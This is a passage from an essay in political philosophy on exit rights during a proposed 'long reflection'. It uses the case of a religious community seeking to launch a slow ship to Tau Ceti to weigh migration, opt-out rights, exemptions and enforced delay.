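The critic who expects the long reflection to bring stagnation agrees that where people choose to move is good evidence of what they want. But a society may be pleasant to live in because other societies do the work it depends on. Suppose one country raises many children, and another raises none but is slightly happier. When the children grow up, they move to the childless country. That country looks better if we judge by the number of arrivals, but it would die out without the other one.

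This problem would be partly solved if the childless country had to pay something towards raising its future citizens, because people could then see whether it was still attractive. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati made a similar proposal in the 1970s for an extra tax on skilled emigrants from poor countries, to benefit the countries they had left.

MacAskill suggests limiting a country's population to prevent conquest, but this creates a more serious difficulty. The critic suggests that the United States and its close allies may already be strong enough to conquer the world. If so, the United States might have to stop all immigration on the first day of the reflection, and perhaps deport people. Migrants who preferred the United States then couldn't show it by moving there.

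People would also rush to enter a popular country before it reached its limit, as in a bank run. If a country reached its limit through births, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the limit without atrocities.

Applications could replace some of the lost evidence. For many years, millions of people entered the annual lottery for about 55,000 American diversity visas, which showed that they wanted to move there even though few could. An application is weaker evidence than a move because applying takes much less effort. Applying also doesn't protect the applicant, who still has to live under the ruler she hoped to escape.

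A country at its population limit could instead help newcomers found a separate state with the same laws. But the two states would probably be allies, and a rule meant to prevent conquest would have to count allies' populations together. Limiting armies would make more sense than limiting populations, since a country can admit a million refugees without threatening anybody.

### A pause with no outside

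Completely free migration would let people escape a corrupt mayor or an intolerant church, and the number who left would show which local arrangements people disliked. But everyone would still live under the pause, so nobody could escape the commissioners who enforced it or show by moving that it was a mistake.

Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the defenders some support. He expects people with nowhere to go to use voice instead. In the largest capitalist countries, he argues, owners of capital cannot easily flee, so they try harder to win over the public and are readier to accept reforms. Similarly, people who wanted to leave for the stars would have to stay and argue, and the reflection would benefit from their arguments. Hirschman also describes an American preference for the neatness of exit over the "messiness and heartbreak of voice", which settlers could indulge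 by moving to the frontier. If people could easily leave the reflection, it might lose its most determined critics.

But voice often works better when rulers know that people can leave. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through it. Crowds in Leipzig then demanded reform, chanting that they were staying. Hirschman concluded in a 1993 essay that exit and voice had strengthened each other. If the East German government had controlled every country, people would have had nowhere to escape to, and the Leipzig protests might have had less effect.

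A settlement around another star would be outside the pause, but its settlers might not be freer. *Engineering Territory*, a study of Silicon Valley's plans for floating cities, online states and space colonies, argues that such projects really aim to recreate the territorial rule of states in new places. Ramsahoye adds that distance could protect a settlement's harmful values from outside influence for thousands of years.

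### Four rights and one departing community

People who object to a worldwide reflection might claim any of four rights:

1. to move from one society to another;
2. to found a new society;
3. to refuse to take part in the deliberation;
4. to be exempt from the ban on irreversible acts.

Moving and founding are exit rights because people use them to leave one jurisdiction for another. Refusal and exemption are opt-out rights, which people can use without leaving.

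Suppose 5,000 members of a religious community believe God has commanded them to carry life to Tau Ceti, a star about 12 light years away. Their ship would take 240 years to get there at 5% of the speed of light.

The organisers of a pause could let members of the community move to any country that would admit them, because people can move back. This would not help the believers reach Tau Ceti. It would matter much more to a teenager who did not share her parents' faith, since she could leave the community before the launch but not after it.

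The community could also found a town with its own laws. Ramsahoye notes that existing states own nearly all the land, so people who dislike every existing society have nowhere to start another. He considers charter cities the closest thing to a right of exit for groups. In a more advanced society, the community could build a habitat orbiting the sun and live there much as it would on the ship.

A few generations in such a habitat would teach them a lot. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a set of connected greenhouses in Arizona, for two years. The oxygen level fell from about 21% to about 14%, and their managers had to pump more in, which nobody could do for a ship on its way to Tau Ceti.

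A large habitat with an engine is almost a starship, so inspectors would have to watch for fuel. Getting a million-tonne ship up to speed would take roughly 180 times the energy humanity now uses in a year, not counting the energy needed to slow down. Inspectors could therefore look for very large energy stores without interfering in the community's beliefs or family life.

**Refusing to deliberate.** The believers may think that God has already told them what is valuable, and that debating the question would be sinful. Nozick's later work supports their right to stay away, since skipping a debate violates nobody's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes his view that a society should use coercion only to enforce "the ethics of respect", a set of negative rights such as the right not to suffer violence.

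Letting people opt out would do little harm, as long as the organisers did not treat silence as consent. But if most people with unusual views stayed away, the debate would become much less useful. The right to opt out is also harder to justify when parents exercise it for their children. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had heard from only one of the children. A child who never hears the arguments against her parents' religion may not realise that she would like to leave.

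To launch the ship, the believers would need an exemption from the ban. Governments often exempt people from a rule if a few exceptions do not defeat its purpose. In 1965, for example, the US Congress excused self-employed Amish people from paying into Social Security if they gave up its benefits, and this had little effect on the system. But nobody could safely exempt even one laboratory from a ban on mirror bacteria.

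A single slow ship is more like the Amish case than it first appears. At 5% of the speed of light, the community's descendants could travel at most 500 light years during a reflection of 10,000 years. Between one and two million stars lie within that distance, out of at least 100 billion in the galaxy. Even if the descendants settled all of them, they would hold no more than about 0.002% of the galaxy's stars, and later generations could still decide what to do with the rest.

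A religious community exempted from the reflection could use ships close to the speed of light to spread across 10,000 light years and settle perhaps two billion stars, or up to 2% of the galaxy. Nobody who set out from Earth after the reflection could overtake them. Other groups would ask for the same exemption, and it would be hard to refuse secular communities after granting it to a religious one. If enough groups left, the settlement of the galaxy would be well under way before the reflection ended.

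Kukathas's principle does not clearly give the believers a right to launch. They have an interest in not being forced to act against their conscience, but a ban on launching does not force them to do anything, and they could refuse to work for the authority that enforced it. If they only wanted to avoid taking part in a sinful society, a habitat around the sun would satisfy them. But they believe God has commanded them to go, so they see staying as disobedience. If the organisers accepted every claim of this kind, anyone with a strong enough belief could do whatever the pause was meant to prevent.

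### Leaving on conditions, or later

The organisers might let the ship go if the community promised to settle only Tau Ceti and send no ships onward until the reflection ended. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which some planets govern themselves with little outside interference, while communities across large regions of space agree to a few rules that keep the peace. A ban on further expansion could be one of these rules.

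The promise would bind people who had never made it. The great-great-grandchildren of the first crew might see no reason to obey a distant authority that none of them had voted for. A message from Earth would take 12 years to arrive, and a ship sent to stop them would take 240. The organisers could put machines on board to prevent any further launch, but that would impose a rule the settlers could never change, which is what the long reflection was supposed to prevent. Machines that switched themselves off after a fixed period would be less objectionable, though settlers born during that period would still have no way to appeal.

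The organisers could also require the community to protect its own dissenters. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* argues that in settlements beyond Earth, leaving will be difficult and survival will depend on rigid organisation. Most people born on the ship would never have a chance to leave it.

The settlement of Pitcairn Island shows how badly things can go when people cannot leave. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* landed there with a group of Polynesian men and women, some of whom they had carried off by force. The mutineers burned the ship. Within four years, fighting among the men had killed most of them. The women built a boat to escape, but it capsized and they had to stay.

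This is a strong reason to insist, before the launch, on elections, a free press and protection for dissenters, but nobody on Earth could enforce these conditions afterwards. It is a weaker reason to forbid the voyage, since parents who emigrate always choose for their children, although most emigrants' children could at least hope to return.

Delay is easier to enforce than a promise. The community could register its plans, wait a fixed time while others looked for dangers, and then leave unless those others had found a serious one. Tau Ceti will still be within reach in 10,000 years. Goldstein and Salib point out that each year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach, but this applies to distant galaxies. The organisers could also reserve Tau Ceti for the community, so that its members would not have to hurry to get there before somebody else.

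But a right to leave after a fixed delay would also limit the pause. If any group could launch after 50 years' notice, the ban on settling other stars would last only 50 years for a group that gave notice on the first day. Some of the believers would live to see the launch, and the critics would have half a century to make their case. If the organisers wanted a pause of 10,000 years, they could promise the believers only that their remote descendants might go, which would not help anyone who believed God had commanded her to go herself.
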